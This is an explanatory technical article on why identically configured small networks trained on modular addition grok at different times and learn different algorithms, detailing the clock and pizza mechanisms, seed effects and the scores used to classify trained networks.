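# Why identically trained small networks learn different algorithms and grok at different times

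## What is grokking, and what does a random seed change?

Grokking is a delayed form of learning that occurs in some neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights gradually until the function's answers match a set of training examples. Normally a network generalizes, or improves on unfamiliar examples, as it improves on the training examples. A network that groks answers every training example correctly early on but stays near chance on all other examples for a long time, then fairly abruptly learns to answer those correctly too.

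Researchers mostly study this in very small networks that learn the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 makes 1. A person can work out from the weights of such a small network how it computes an answer, and training one takes little enough computation to repeat hundreds of times. Two networks with the same design and settings can learn to compute the sum in different ways, and one may generalize much later than the other, or not at all. They differ only in the random seed, the number a training program uses to generate its random choices.

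### The task and the two standard networks

In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing the sum by p, which is called the modulus. Since a and b can each take p values, the task is a table of p² entries, or 12,769 for p = 113, a common choice. The experimenter trains the network on a random share of the entries, called the training fraction, and tests it on the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compared filling in the missing entries to solving a Sudoku. This is harder than it sounds, because the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input marks 4 as the successor of 3, so the network has to learn any such structure from the table.

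Both standard designs begin with an embedding, a list of adjustable numbers for each symbol. The simpler design, a two-layer perceptron (MLP), adds the embeddings of a and b and passes the sum to a layer of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero. A second set of weights converts the neurons' outputs into p scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a network of this kind in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*.

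The other design is a one-layer transformer, which reads a, b and an equals sign as a sequence. Before the neurons, it runs an attention step, in which the position of the equals sign gathers information from a and b in proportions that can depend on a and b. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a version with embeddings of 128 numbers, four attention heads (attention steps that run side by side) and 512 neurons.

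Training is much the same for both. The program turns the logits into probabilities and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. An optimizer, usually AdamW, then adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, using a step size adapted to that weight. AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero at every step, which is called weight decay.

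### Grokking, and how to time it

Power and colleagues named the effect. Their best-known curve comes from a two-layer transformer that learned division mod 97 from half of the table. For non-zero numbers, this task is the same as subtraction mod 96 with the symbols renamed. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalizing to the held-out entries until step 100,000, and its accuracy on them took close to 1,000,000 steps to reach the same level. In between, the held-out loss got worse.

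That run was deliberately extreme. In most experiments, Power and colleagues used AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and stopped after 100,000 steps. For this one they turned weight decay off and allowed ten times as many steps, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. The length of the delay also depends heavily on the fraction of the table used for training. On a related table, which lists how permutations of five objects combine, each percentage point of training data removed in the range of about 25 to 30% raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. Nanda and colleagues saw immediate generalization when the network trained on 60% or more of the table for p = 113. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks, by manipulating what they take to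 be its cause, a mismatch in how training and test loss depend on the size of the weights.

Runs are compared by grokking time, the training step at which held-out accuracy passes a stated threshold, and by grok rate, the share of seeds that pass it before training stops. Both depend on the experimenter's choices. Power and colleagues set the threshold at 99%. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses 95%, and Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, uses 70% for a tiny transformer trained on sums with a modulus of at most 10. The threshold probably matters less than these differences suggest, since held-out accuracy tends to rise sharply once it starts to move, and Ootani reports that the pattern of grok rates in that study holds when the threshold changes.

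The training budget is a more serious problem. Power and colleagues' famous run would have counted as a failure under the 100,000-step limit they normally used. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which allows 150,000 steps, reports a borderline setting in which chance fluctuations alone can decide whether a network generalizes in time. So "never generalized" nearly always means "had not generalized when the experimenter stopped". Differences in units can also mislead, because some studies count optimizer steps and others count epochs, which are full passes over the training data. The two counts are equal only when the network processes all its training data at every step.

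### Frequencies

Small networks that generalize on addition modulo p very often place the numbers 0 to p − 1 on a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πka/p. The frequency k is how many times the numbers wind around the circle.

When p = 7 and k = 1, each number sits one seventh of a turn after the one before, so the order round the circle is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. With k = 2, each number sits two sevenths of a turn after the one before, so the sequence goes round twice and the order becomes 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Addition works equally well on either circle. On the second, 3 sits at six sevenths of a turn and 5 at three sevenths. These add up to nine sevenths, which is one full turn plus two sevenths, the position of 1. This is correct because 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

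For p = 7, the frequency k = 5 gives the same circle as k = 2 with the direction reversed. The same is true of k and p − k in general, so an odd prime p has (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, which is three for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113.

### What Nanda and colleagues found in one transformer

Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer on 30% of the table for p = 113, roughly 3,800 pairs, with a weight decay of 1, for 40,000 epochs. It grokked after about 10,000. They then reverse-engineered the network, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. The network had arranged its numbers on circles and made significant use of only five of the 56 frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle it added the angles of a and b, a computation that later work calls the clock. It then gave each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the five frequencies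 k.

At any one frequency, the cosine reaches its maximum exactly when c is the right answer, but some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 against 1 for the correct one, and a little noise can erase that margin. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 still scores high at both frequencies, and it takes a further frequency such as 52 to lower its total.

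The evidence for this account is unusually good for the field. The five-cosine formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss rose sharply. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest seems to have been noise.

Knowing which frequencies the finished network used, they could go back through its training and ask when those frequencies had started to do any work. They tracked two quantities. Restricted loss is the loss of the network when its logits keep only the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the logits keep everything else. Training fell into three phases:

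- **Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fall together while held-out loss stays high. The network fits its examples without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Training and held-out loss both stay flat, and from outside nothing seems to happen. But excluded loss rises, so the fit to the training data has come to rely on the five frequencies, and restricted loss begins to drop. The total size of the weights shrinks, which points to weight decay as the driving force.
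- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay strips out the memorized part, which costs more weight than the circular solution and is no longer needed. Held-out loss suddenly collapses.

The jump in accuracy thus comes after the network has built the mechanism behind it. This has become the standard account, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of mechanistic interpretability, repeats it. But the account relies on hindsight, because the measures need the final frequencies as an input. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

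### What a seed fixes

The seed determines the random choices in a training run, which are the initial weights, which entries of the table go into the training set and, when the network trains on small batches, the order of the examples. Studies differ in which of these vary. Nanda and colleagues used all the training data at every step, so there was no batch order to vary. Ootani started every run from the same pretrained network, so the seed changed only the data split and the batch order. Even so, held-out accuracy for (a + b) mod 10 jumped anywhere from about epoch 320 to about epoch 760 across ten seeds. Different initial weights are evidently not the only source of variation in when networks grok, at least in a network of 12,000 weights.

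Even with the same seed, a network may grok in one run and not in another. Ootani reran the same seeds with a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds up rounded numbers, and 49 of 300 runs switched between grokking and not grokking. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor switched 19 of 100. Neither change detectably altered the overall grok rate. This evidence comes from one preprint by one author.

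The modulus, training fraction, network design, learning rate and weight decay are settings, which stay the same when only the seed changes. Settings can cause failures that look like bad luck. For example, with a modulus of 53, the transformers of Nanda and colleagues never generalized at a weight decay of 1 but did at a weight decay of 5.

Two runs can differ in the algorithm they end up with, in the frequencies on which that algorithm operates, and in the time they take. It pays to keep these apart, because the answers differ. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the design and settings of the first, changing only the seed. By their analysis all five learned the same algorithm. All five had also finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times. The frequencies differed as well:

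| Run (Nanda and colleagues, p = 113) | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Of the ten pairs of runs, three share one frequency and the rest share none. If each run had picked its frequencies at random from the 56, we would expect about three such overlaps. The table shows no sign of a preference for some frequencies, but five runs are too few to rule out a mild one.

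The algorithm a network learns can vary too. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition mod 59 and report that small changes to settings and initial weights can lead networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms from the same training set.

### The universality hypothesis

These differences matter beyond arithmetic because interpretability research relies on the assumption that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A circuit is a set of features inside a network together with the weights that connect them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed this idea in *Zoom In*, after finding neurons that detect curves in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. They presented the claim as deliberately speculative and compared it with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the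 last of which was badly wrong.

If the universality hypothesis is true, researchers can study one small network closely and learn something about others, including the large ones people use. If it is false, they would do better to work on automated tools that examine each large network directly. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that common principles exist but that each network implements them somewhat arbitrarily. They trained networks on a family of tasks that includes modular addition, and concluded that their results support the weak form and count against the strong one.

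Comparing runs that differ only in their seed is about the easiest test for strong universality to pass, since the design, task and settings are all identical. With modular addition, researchers can also check the networks against a known algorithm, whereas most comparisons between networks rely on statistical similarity. The result still depends on what counts as the same circuit. The five networks in the table above are different under a strict definition, but a lenient definition would treat them as the same because they all use one formula with different values of k. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and argues that even the algorithms Zhong and colleagues distinguish are versions of one abstract procedure.

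## How do the clock and pizza algorithms add two numbers?

Both algorithms place the numbers 0 to p − 1 on circles and give the correct answer the highest logit. The clock adds the angles of the two input points on a circle, while the pizza averages the points and finds the answer from the direction of their midpoint. Averaging is easier for a network, but it leaves a very faint signal when the points lie on opposite sides of the circle, and pizza networks contain extra components that compensate for this.

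### The clock

Let w = 2πk/p, the angle between one number and the next on a circle with frequency k. The embedding of a contains the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), and that of b contains (cos wb, sin wb). The answer is at the angle w(a + b). Adding p to a number moves it k whole turns, back to the same place, so the network does not have to take a remainder.

The network holds coordinates, though, and has no direct access to the angles. To get the coordinates of the sum, it has to use two identities from school trigonometry:

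- cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
- sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Every term multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. A layer of weights can't do this on its own, because it can only scale its inputs and add them. In a transformer, attention can do the multiplication, because the proportions in which it mixes information from a and b can depend on a and b.

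In the last step, the network compares the result with each candidate answer c. It multiplies cos w(a + b) by cos wc and sin w(a + b) by sin wc, then adds the products. By the same kind of identity, the sum equals cos w(a + b − c), which is the logit for c. Because cos wc and sin wc are fixed for each c, the network can store them in its output weights, so this step needs only scaling and adding.

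With p = 7 and k = 1, each step around the circle is 51.4°. To add 5 and 4, the clock algorithm adds 257.1° and 205.7° to get 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The logit is 1 for the correct answer, 2, 0.62 for its neighbours 1 and 3, −0.22 for 0 and 4, and −0.90 for 5 and 6.

Nanda and colleagues, who discovered this procedure and called it Fourier multiplication, found the products inside their main network. Its 512 neurons affect the logits almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of its five frequencies. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the neurons' combined output was 44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb, or nearly 44 times the first identity above. The identities accounted for 93 to 98% of the variance along each of the ten directions.

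### The pizza

If the attention is uniform, the network gives a and b equal weight whatever they are, and nothing multiplies them. The neurons receive the plain sum of the two embeddings, which up to a factor of 2 is the midpoint between the two points on the circle. Zhong and colleagues worked out how a network can still get the answer from there. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

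The part on the right is a direction at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre of the circle and depends only on the difference between a and b.

Halving an angle gives two possible directions, 180° apart, so pairs with the same answer can have midpoints in opposite directions. When p = 7, for example, 1 + 1 and 5 + 4 both leave 2, but the midpoint for (1, 1) points at 51.4° and the midpoint for (5, 4) points at 231.4°. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. For p = 7 there are seven such lines, one for each answer, 25.7° apart. The points closer to one line than to any other form two opposite wedges, like slices of a pizza.

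To find the answer, the network has to double the angle of the midpoint, since doubling sends both ends of a line to the same place. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. The two sides agree exactly at multiples of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. Call the coordinates of the midpoint x and y. The rest of the calculation takes three steps:

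1. Compute |x| − |y|. This is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b).
2. Do the same with the axes turned by 45°, which means computing (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. This is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · sin w(a + b).
3. Multiply the two results by cos wc and sin wc and add them, as the clock does.

The pizza algorithm's logit for answer c is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c), which is the clock's logit with an extra factor. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but they can only approximate a product.

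For (5, 4) with k = 1, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70). The first step gives −0.14 and the second gives 0.79. These are the coordinates of a point at an angle of about 100°, close to the 102.9° of the number 2. The logit of 2 is 0.81, well ahead of 0.53 for 1 and 0.47 for 3, so the approximation loses a little accuracy but still gives the right answer.

The network could instead compute how far the midpoint lies along each of the seven lines and take the absolute value. Zhong and colleagues mention this possibility but report that it is uncommon in trained networks.

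### The pizza's weak spot

The extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| multiplies every logit, so it shrinks the lead of the right answer over the other answers. For (5, 4) the factor is 0.90, and the right answer leads the neighbouring answers by 0.34. For (0, 3), whose points lie almost opposite each other, the factor is 0.22 and the lead is only 0.08. The factor for the most nearly opposite pairs shrinks as p grows, and is 0.027 for p = 59. If p is even, some pairs are exactly opposite and their midpoints all fall on the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are such pairs, and the network cannot use the midpoint to tell their different sums apart.

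This weakness extends beyond the construction with four absolute values. Zhong and colleagues prove that any linear combination of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that treats a and b alike must equal cos(w(a − b)/2) times some function of a + b. The proof covers only linear combinations, so a network with several ReLUs could in principle avoid this dependence on a − b. But the researchers found the same pattern in their trained networks, so they treat this dependence as the defining feature of the pizza algorithm.

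One remedy is to run the same algorithm on circles with other frequencies, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be neighbours on another. The table gives the pizza's factor for p = 7, with the distance between a and b counted the short way round:

| Distance between a and b | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, such as (5, 4) | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
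| 2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3, such as (0, 3) | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Each circle is weak at a different distance between the two inputs. With k = 2, the factor for (0, 3) is back at 0.90. When a network adds the logits from all three circles, the right answer's total is 1.75 for every pair of different numbers.

The clock does not have this weakness, but it also benefits from several circles, because wrong answers that score highly on one circle can score poorly on others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* estimates how many frequencies are enough, assuming that they are random and that each contributes an equal cosine to the logits. With about ln p frequencies, the correct answer has a 50% chance of leading every wrong answer by at least 15% of the correct answer's logit. For p = 113 that is 4.7 frequencies, and the main network of Nanda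 and colleagues used five. The agreement is encouraging but loose, since the estimate depends on the chosen margin. A network can also solve the task with a single frequency, but the margins are poor and training rarely produces such a network.

### Accompanying pizzas

A second pizza at another frequency is one way to handle the nearly opposite pairs. Zhong and colleagues found that their pizza networks also contain a more specialized remedy, which they call an accompanying pizza. If the main pizza has frequency k, the accompanying one has frequency 2k, so numbers nearly opposite each other on the main circle lie close together on the accompanying circle.

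Angles on the accompanying circle are all twice as large. Half of the sum's angle there is therefore the full angle of the sum on the main circle, and the midpoint is

cos w(a − b) × (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)),

where w still belongs to the main frequency k. No doubling is necessary, so the network needs only output weights to use this midpoint. For nearly opposite pairs, cos w(a − b) is close to −1, so the midpoint points directly away from the right answer. The output weights reverse the sign, and the accompanying pizza adds −cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c) to the logits.

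In the example with p = 7 and k = 1, the accompanying circle contributes 0.90 to the logit of the right answer for (0, 3), where the main pizza contributes only 0.22. For two equal numbers it contributes −1, which would cancel the main pizza completely if both circles counted the same, so it can only help if it is weaker. At a quarter of the main pizza's strength, it would lower the right answer's logit from 1 to about 0.75 at distance 0 and from 0.90 to about 0.75 at distance 1, but raise it from 0.62 to about 0.68 at distance 2 and from 0.22 to about 0.45 at distance 3.

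### Evidence from two trained networks

Zhong and colleagues tested these formulas on two one-layer transformers that they trained on 80% of the addition table mod 59. Model A has uniform attention, while Model B has the usual learned attention. Both answer every pair correctly. The logit of the right answer depends clearly on a − b in Model A, as the pizza formula predicts, but not in Model B. Zhong and colleagues later based one of their two scores for automatically classifying networks on this difference.

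Zhong and colleagues' most informative test is circle isolation. Each number's embedding has 128 dimensions, but most of the differences between numbers lie along a few directions, which principal component analysis can find. They kept two of these directions at a time and deleted the rest of the embedding. In both models, the 59 numbers formed a circle in each resulting plane.

With only its first circle, Model A was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. Model B reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b. So a single circle in Model A fails where the pizza algorithm should be weak, and the other circles correct most of these errors.

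They also compared the logits of each isolated circle in Model A with the two formulas. On all three circles, which had frequencies 17, 3 and 44, the pizza formula explained 99.2 to 99.3% of the variance and the clock formula explained 75.4 to 75.6%. Because the formulas share the factor cos w(a + b − c), the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the pizza formula perfectly. Its fit to Model A is therefore no better than one would expect if the network used the pizza algorithm.

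Model B fits the clock formula less closely. The formula gives the right answer the same logit for every pair, but after circle isolation this logit varied with a + b. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network adds the angles almost without noise, so all pairs with the same sum end at the same point, and that isolation then disturbs the final comparison with the candidate answers. Researchers also dispute whether Model B adds angles at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found the pizza's disc of midpoints in Model B's neurons as well, and concluded that the clock does not occur naturally in practice.

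All three main circles in Model A had an accompanying circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of these, the formula for accompanying pizzas explained 97 to 98% of the logit variance. By the end of training, however, they mattered little. The three accompanying circles alone gave 16.7% accuracy, and deleting just these three from the embedding lowered the accuracy from 100% to 99.7%. (This is higher than the 91.4% above because the rest of the embedding stayed in place.)

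Accompanying circles seem to matter more early in training. In a uniform-attention network after 600 epochs, deleting one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the main circles grow from favourable parts of the random initialization, that accompanying circles form soon afterwards to cover the nearly opposite pairs, and that weight decay then shrinks the accompanying circles. One network at one point in training is weak evidence for this account.

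### How the neurons double the angle

In theory, the pizza algorithm needs only four absolute values, but trained networks use many neurons. Zhong and colleagues traced this in a network with no attention and two hidden layers. The first hidden layer split into groups, each handling one circle and hardly interfering with the others. For one circle, they took the 44 neurons with substantial weights and summed their outputs using the later weights. For a midpoint at angle t on a circle of radius 1, the total was close to 8 cos(2t + 2), which is the doubled angle with a constant shift. The network did not need the second layer's ReLU. When they removed it, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell slightly.

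That shows that the neurons double the angle, but not how. To find out, Zhong and colleagues had to put in the actual weights and look at the result. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) derives the doubling from a pattern in the weights of one-layer transformers with uniform attention and 512 neurons, again on addition mod 59.

Almost every neuron in their main network responds mainly to one frequency and has a preferred direction θ on that frequency's circle. The neuron is active when the midpoint lies within 90° of θ, and most active when the midpoint lies in direction θ. Its output weights raise the logits of answers at angles near 2θ. Yip and colleagues found that the output angle is almost exactly twice the input angle for every neuron, and that the neurons' directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

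This is enough to double the angle of any midpoint. A midpoint at angle s activates the neurons with directions near s, which favour answers near 2s. A midpoint on the opposite side activates the neurons with directions near s + 180°, which favour answers near 2s + 360°. That is the same angle as 2s, so both ends of a line lead to the same answer.

With infinitely many neurons, spread perfectly evenly, the sum over neurons would become an integral that has an exact solution. Integrated over all directions θ,

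∫ ReLU(cos(s − θ)) · cos(wc − 2θ) dθ = (2/3) · cos(2s − wc).

Since s is w(a + b)/2, the right-hand side is two thirds of cos w(a + b − c). Multiplying this by the length of the midpoint gives the pizza logit. A network with a finite number of neurons approximates the integral with a sum, like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose width comes from the size of the neuron's weights. In the main network, the sum differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5% of the integral's typical size at each of the four frequencies.

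Yip and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed upper limit on this error from the weights alone. The limits were between 48 and 70% of the integral's typical size, and any limit under 100% is informative. The actual errors were much smaller, and Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how neighbouring rectangles compensate for each other.

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks that differed only in the seed, and the pattern varied more than the main example suggests. In 100 of the networks, the main input frequency matched the main output frequency for every neuron. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons failed to match. They checked the remaining properties only in the 100 networks with a full match. In 78 of these, the doubling of the angle held closely at every frequency, and in 54 the directions were spread roughly evenly.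 The approximation's error stayed under 10% for 82% of the circles in these 100 networks, so it tolerates some irregularity. Networks with the same design and general algorithm can therefore follow the pattern more or less closely, depending on the seed.

### Pizza networks whose logits look like a clock's

When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their main network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula explained 86%. This is odd because the network has uniform attention, so it should not be able to run the clock algorithm.

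Besides its main frequency, almost every neuron also responds weakly to a second one, usually twice the main frequency. For example, neurons at frequency 12 also respond to 24, and those at 22 respond to 15, which gives the same circle as 44 when p = 59. Yip and colleagues calculated that this second component adds a multiple of −cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c) to the logits, which is the formula for an accompanying pizza. It raises the correct answer's logit when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. That logit then depends less on a − b, so the total resembles a clock.

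To test for an underlying pizza algorithm, each ReLU can be split into two parts, since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The absolute-value part does the doubling, and its output alone fits the pizza formula with 99% of the variance explained, against 85% for the clock formula. The linear part supplies the correction.

The result from Yip and colleagues is compatible with what Zhong and colleagues measured in Model A. Isolating a main circle removes the circle with twice its frequency, which carries the correction, leaving only the uncorrected pizza algorithm. But Model A's complete logits also clearly depended on a − b, possibly because the networks were trained differently. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2 and Yip and colleagues used 0.01. If weight decay shrinks accompanying circles, more of the correction should remain in the networks of Yip and colleagues. Either way, the logits of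 a complete network don't reliably show which algorithm it uses.

### Embeddings that are not circles

Both algorithms assume that the embedding consists of circles, but in many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, plots of the embedding show other shapes. Sometimes the first principal component forms a straight line when the numbers are suitably ordered. Sometimes the first three components trace a looping curve similar to a Lissajous curve, which is the path of a point that oscillates at different frequencies in perpendicular directions.

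These networks are common. To filter them out, Zhong and colleagues defined a score called circularity, which measures how closely each of the first four principal components follows a single cosine wave. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers passed the 99.5% threshold, as did between 6 and 12% of those with two, three or four layers. The clock and the pizza were therefore the main algorithms among a minority of the runs. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless cites Zhong and colleagues as support for a "robust empirical regularity", that networks learning modular addition organize into a two-dimensional circle. That description is fair for the networks that researchers have analyzed in detail, but less so for all the networks they have trained.

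Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular embeddings for later study, and an appendix to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* offers an explanation. It identifies the frequency of each principal component and shows that plotting two components against each other gives a circle if their frequencies match and a Lissajous curve if they differ. In one example, the network's neurons work at frequencies 35, 25, 8 and 42, and the strange shapes appear when the plot pairs components with different frequencies. On this account, the network's embeddings contain ordinary circles, and the strange shapes come from plotting a coordinate of one circle against a coordinate of another.

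The appendix claims to answer all the open problems of Zhong and colleagues about non-circular embeddings, which seems too strong. The circularity score examines components one at a time, so a network with only pure-wave components would pass even if some pairs of them formed Lissajous curves. A network that fails must have at least one component that is not a pure wave. Ordinary circles can still produce such a component, because principal component analysis can return mixtures of two circles that are about the same size. Perhaps most of the networks that failed are of this kind and contain clocks or pizzas after all. But explaining the Lissajous curves does not establish that, and the explanation fits the line-like embeddings less obviously.

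## When does training produce a clock, a pizza or something else?

In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, whether a transformer learned a clock or a pizza depended largely on how freely it could use attention and how wide it was. Strong attention favoured the clock, while weak attention or a wide network favoured the pizza. This finding covers networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority of those they trained. The role of the random seed is much less clear, because no two of the transformers they compared differed only in their seed.

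### Two scores for sorting networks

Reverse-engineering networks by hand is too slow for a large survey, so Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between Model A, their typical pizza network, and Model B, their typical clock network, into two scores that a program can compute.

Gradient symmetricity compares how the two inputs affect the output. Take two inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, and call its logit Q(a, b, c). The gradient of Q with respect to the embedding of a is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the embedding, that describes how fast the logit changes as that dimension changes. The embedding of b has a gradient too. Their cosine similarity, written sim, is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Gradient symmetricity is the average over a set S of triples (a, b, c):

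s = (1/|S|) · Σ sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b)

Zhong and colleagues used 100 random triples per network. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

In the pizza algorithm, the logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to one has the same effect as the same change to the other, and the score is 1. In the clock, the gradient of the logit on one circle is at angle w(c − b) with respect to a's embedding and w(c − a) with respect to b's, so their similarity is cos w(a − b). With p = 7 and k = 1, this similarity is 1 for two equal numbers, 0.62 for (5, 4) and −0.90 for (0, 3), and it averages exactly 0 over all pairs. Sampling 100 triples would typically move an ideal clock's score by no more than about 7 percentage points. Model B's score of 33% is far from a pizza's but not especially close to an ideal clock's.

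Distance irrelevance measures how little the difference between a and b matters to the right answer's logit, L(a, b). For each difference d, one takes the standard deviation of L over all pairs with that difference. The average of these, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs, is the score:

q = [(1/p) · Σ_d std of L(i, i + d) over all i] / [std of L(i, j) over all i and j]

q is 0 when the difference between the inputs completely determines the logit, as in the pizza formula, and close to 1 when the difference carries no information about it. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. If the logit's spread is similar at every difference, the difference explains about 97% of the logit's variance in Model A and 28% in Model B. Zhong and colleagues report that q is typically 0 to 0.4 for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks.

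The ratio is undefined for an ideal clock, which gives the right answer the same logit for every pair, so both standard deviations are 0. A real clock's score therefore reflects small irregularities in its logits. The score also doesn't measure how large the variation is.

### What the scores can and cannot show

When the scores conflict, Zhong and colleagues rely on distance irrelevance to identify a pizza, because a pizza is defined by its dependence on a − b. They use gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock, because a clock multiplies its inputs, which makes the gradients for the two inputs differ. Across their main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity close to 1, so the two scores agree on clear pizzas.

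Clocks are harder to establish, because neither high distance irrelevance nor low gradient symmetricity proves that a network uses one. Accompanying pizzas, for example, also raise distance irrelevance by making the right answer's logit more even. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed both scores for perceptrons that receive the embeddings of a and b side by side instead of added together. These networks had the low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance expected of a clock, even though they have no attention with which to multiply.

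Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the scores only detect whether neurons respond differently to a and b. They model a neuron's summed input as cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). If the shifts φ and ψ are equal, the neuron responds most strongly when a and b are the same number, and the network looks like a pizza. If the shifts differ, the network looks more like a clock.

Intermediate scores leave even more room for interpretation. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) computes both scores for two-layer transformers whose inner layers keep their random initial weights, so training changes only the embeddings and output weights. On addition mod 199, it reports 0.88 for each score and calls the solution "Clock-like". Only the distance irrelevance supports that label, because the gradient symmetricity is much closer to Model A's than to Model B's.

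### Which networks count as circular

Both scores are meaningful as signs of a clock or a pizza only if the network places its numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues check this with circularity. Each principal component of the embedding assigns one value v_j to every number j from 0 to p − 1. For each of the first four components, they find the frequency k whose wave fits these values best and calculate the share of the variation that it captures:

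max over k of [2 / (p · Σ_j v_j²)] · |Σ_j v_j · e^(2πi·jk/p)|²

Here i is the imaginary unit. Circularity is the average of the four shares, so it is 1 if each component is a pure wave. Models A and B scored around 99.8%.

The 99.5% threshold is strict because the shares of the four components can fall short of 100% by only 2 percentage points in total. If one component blended two frequencies equally and the other three were perfect, the network would score 87.5% and fail.

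Most of the networks failed:

| Layers | Width | Runs with circular embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, or varied from 32 to 512 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 128 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 128 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 128 | 6.08% |

Most networks in the circular minority had either low gradient symmetricity or low distance irrelevance, so Zhong and colleagues could classify them as clocks or pizzas.

The filter removes more networks in some settings than in others. Non-circular networks are more common with several layers, and Zhong and colleagues also report them at low attention rates, where pizzas occur. A map of clocks and pizzas covers about a third of the one-layer runs, and these are therefore unlikely to be a random sample.

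### Turning attention down

To study the range between Model A's uniform attention and Model B's learned attention, Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting called the attention rate, α. In an ordinary transformer, each attention head produces a table M of weights, which determine how much each position takes from each other position. The experiment replaces it with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a table of ones. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention, and at α = 0 it has uniform attention. The experimenter sets the rate before training, and it stays the same throughout.

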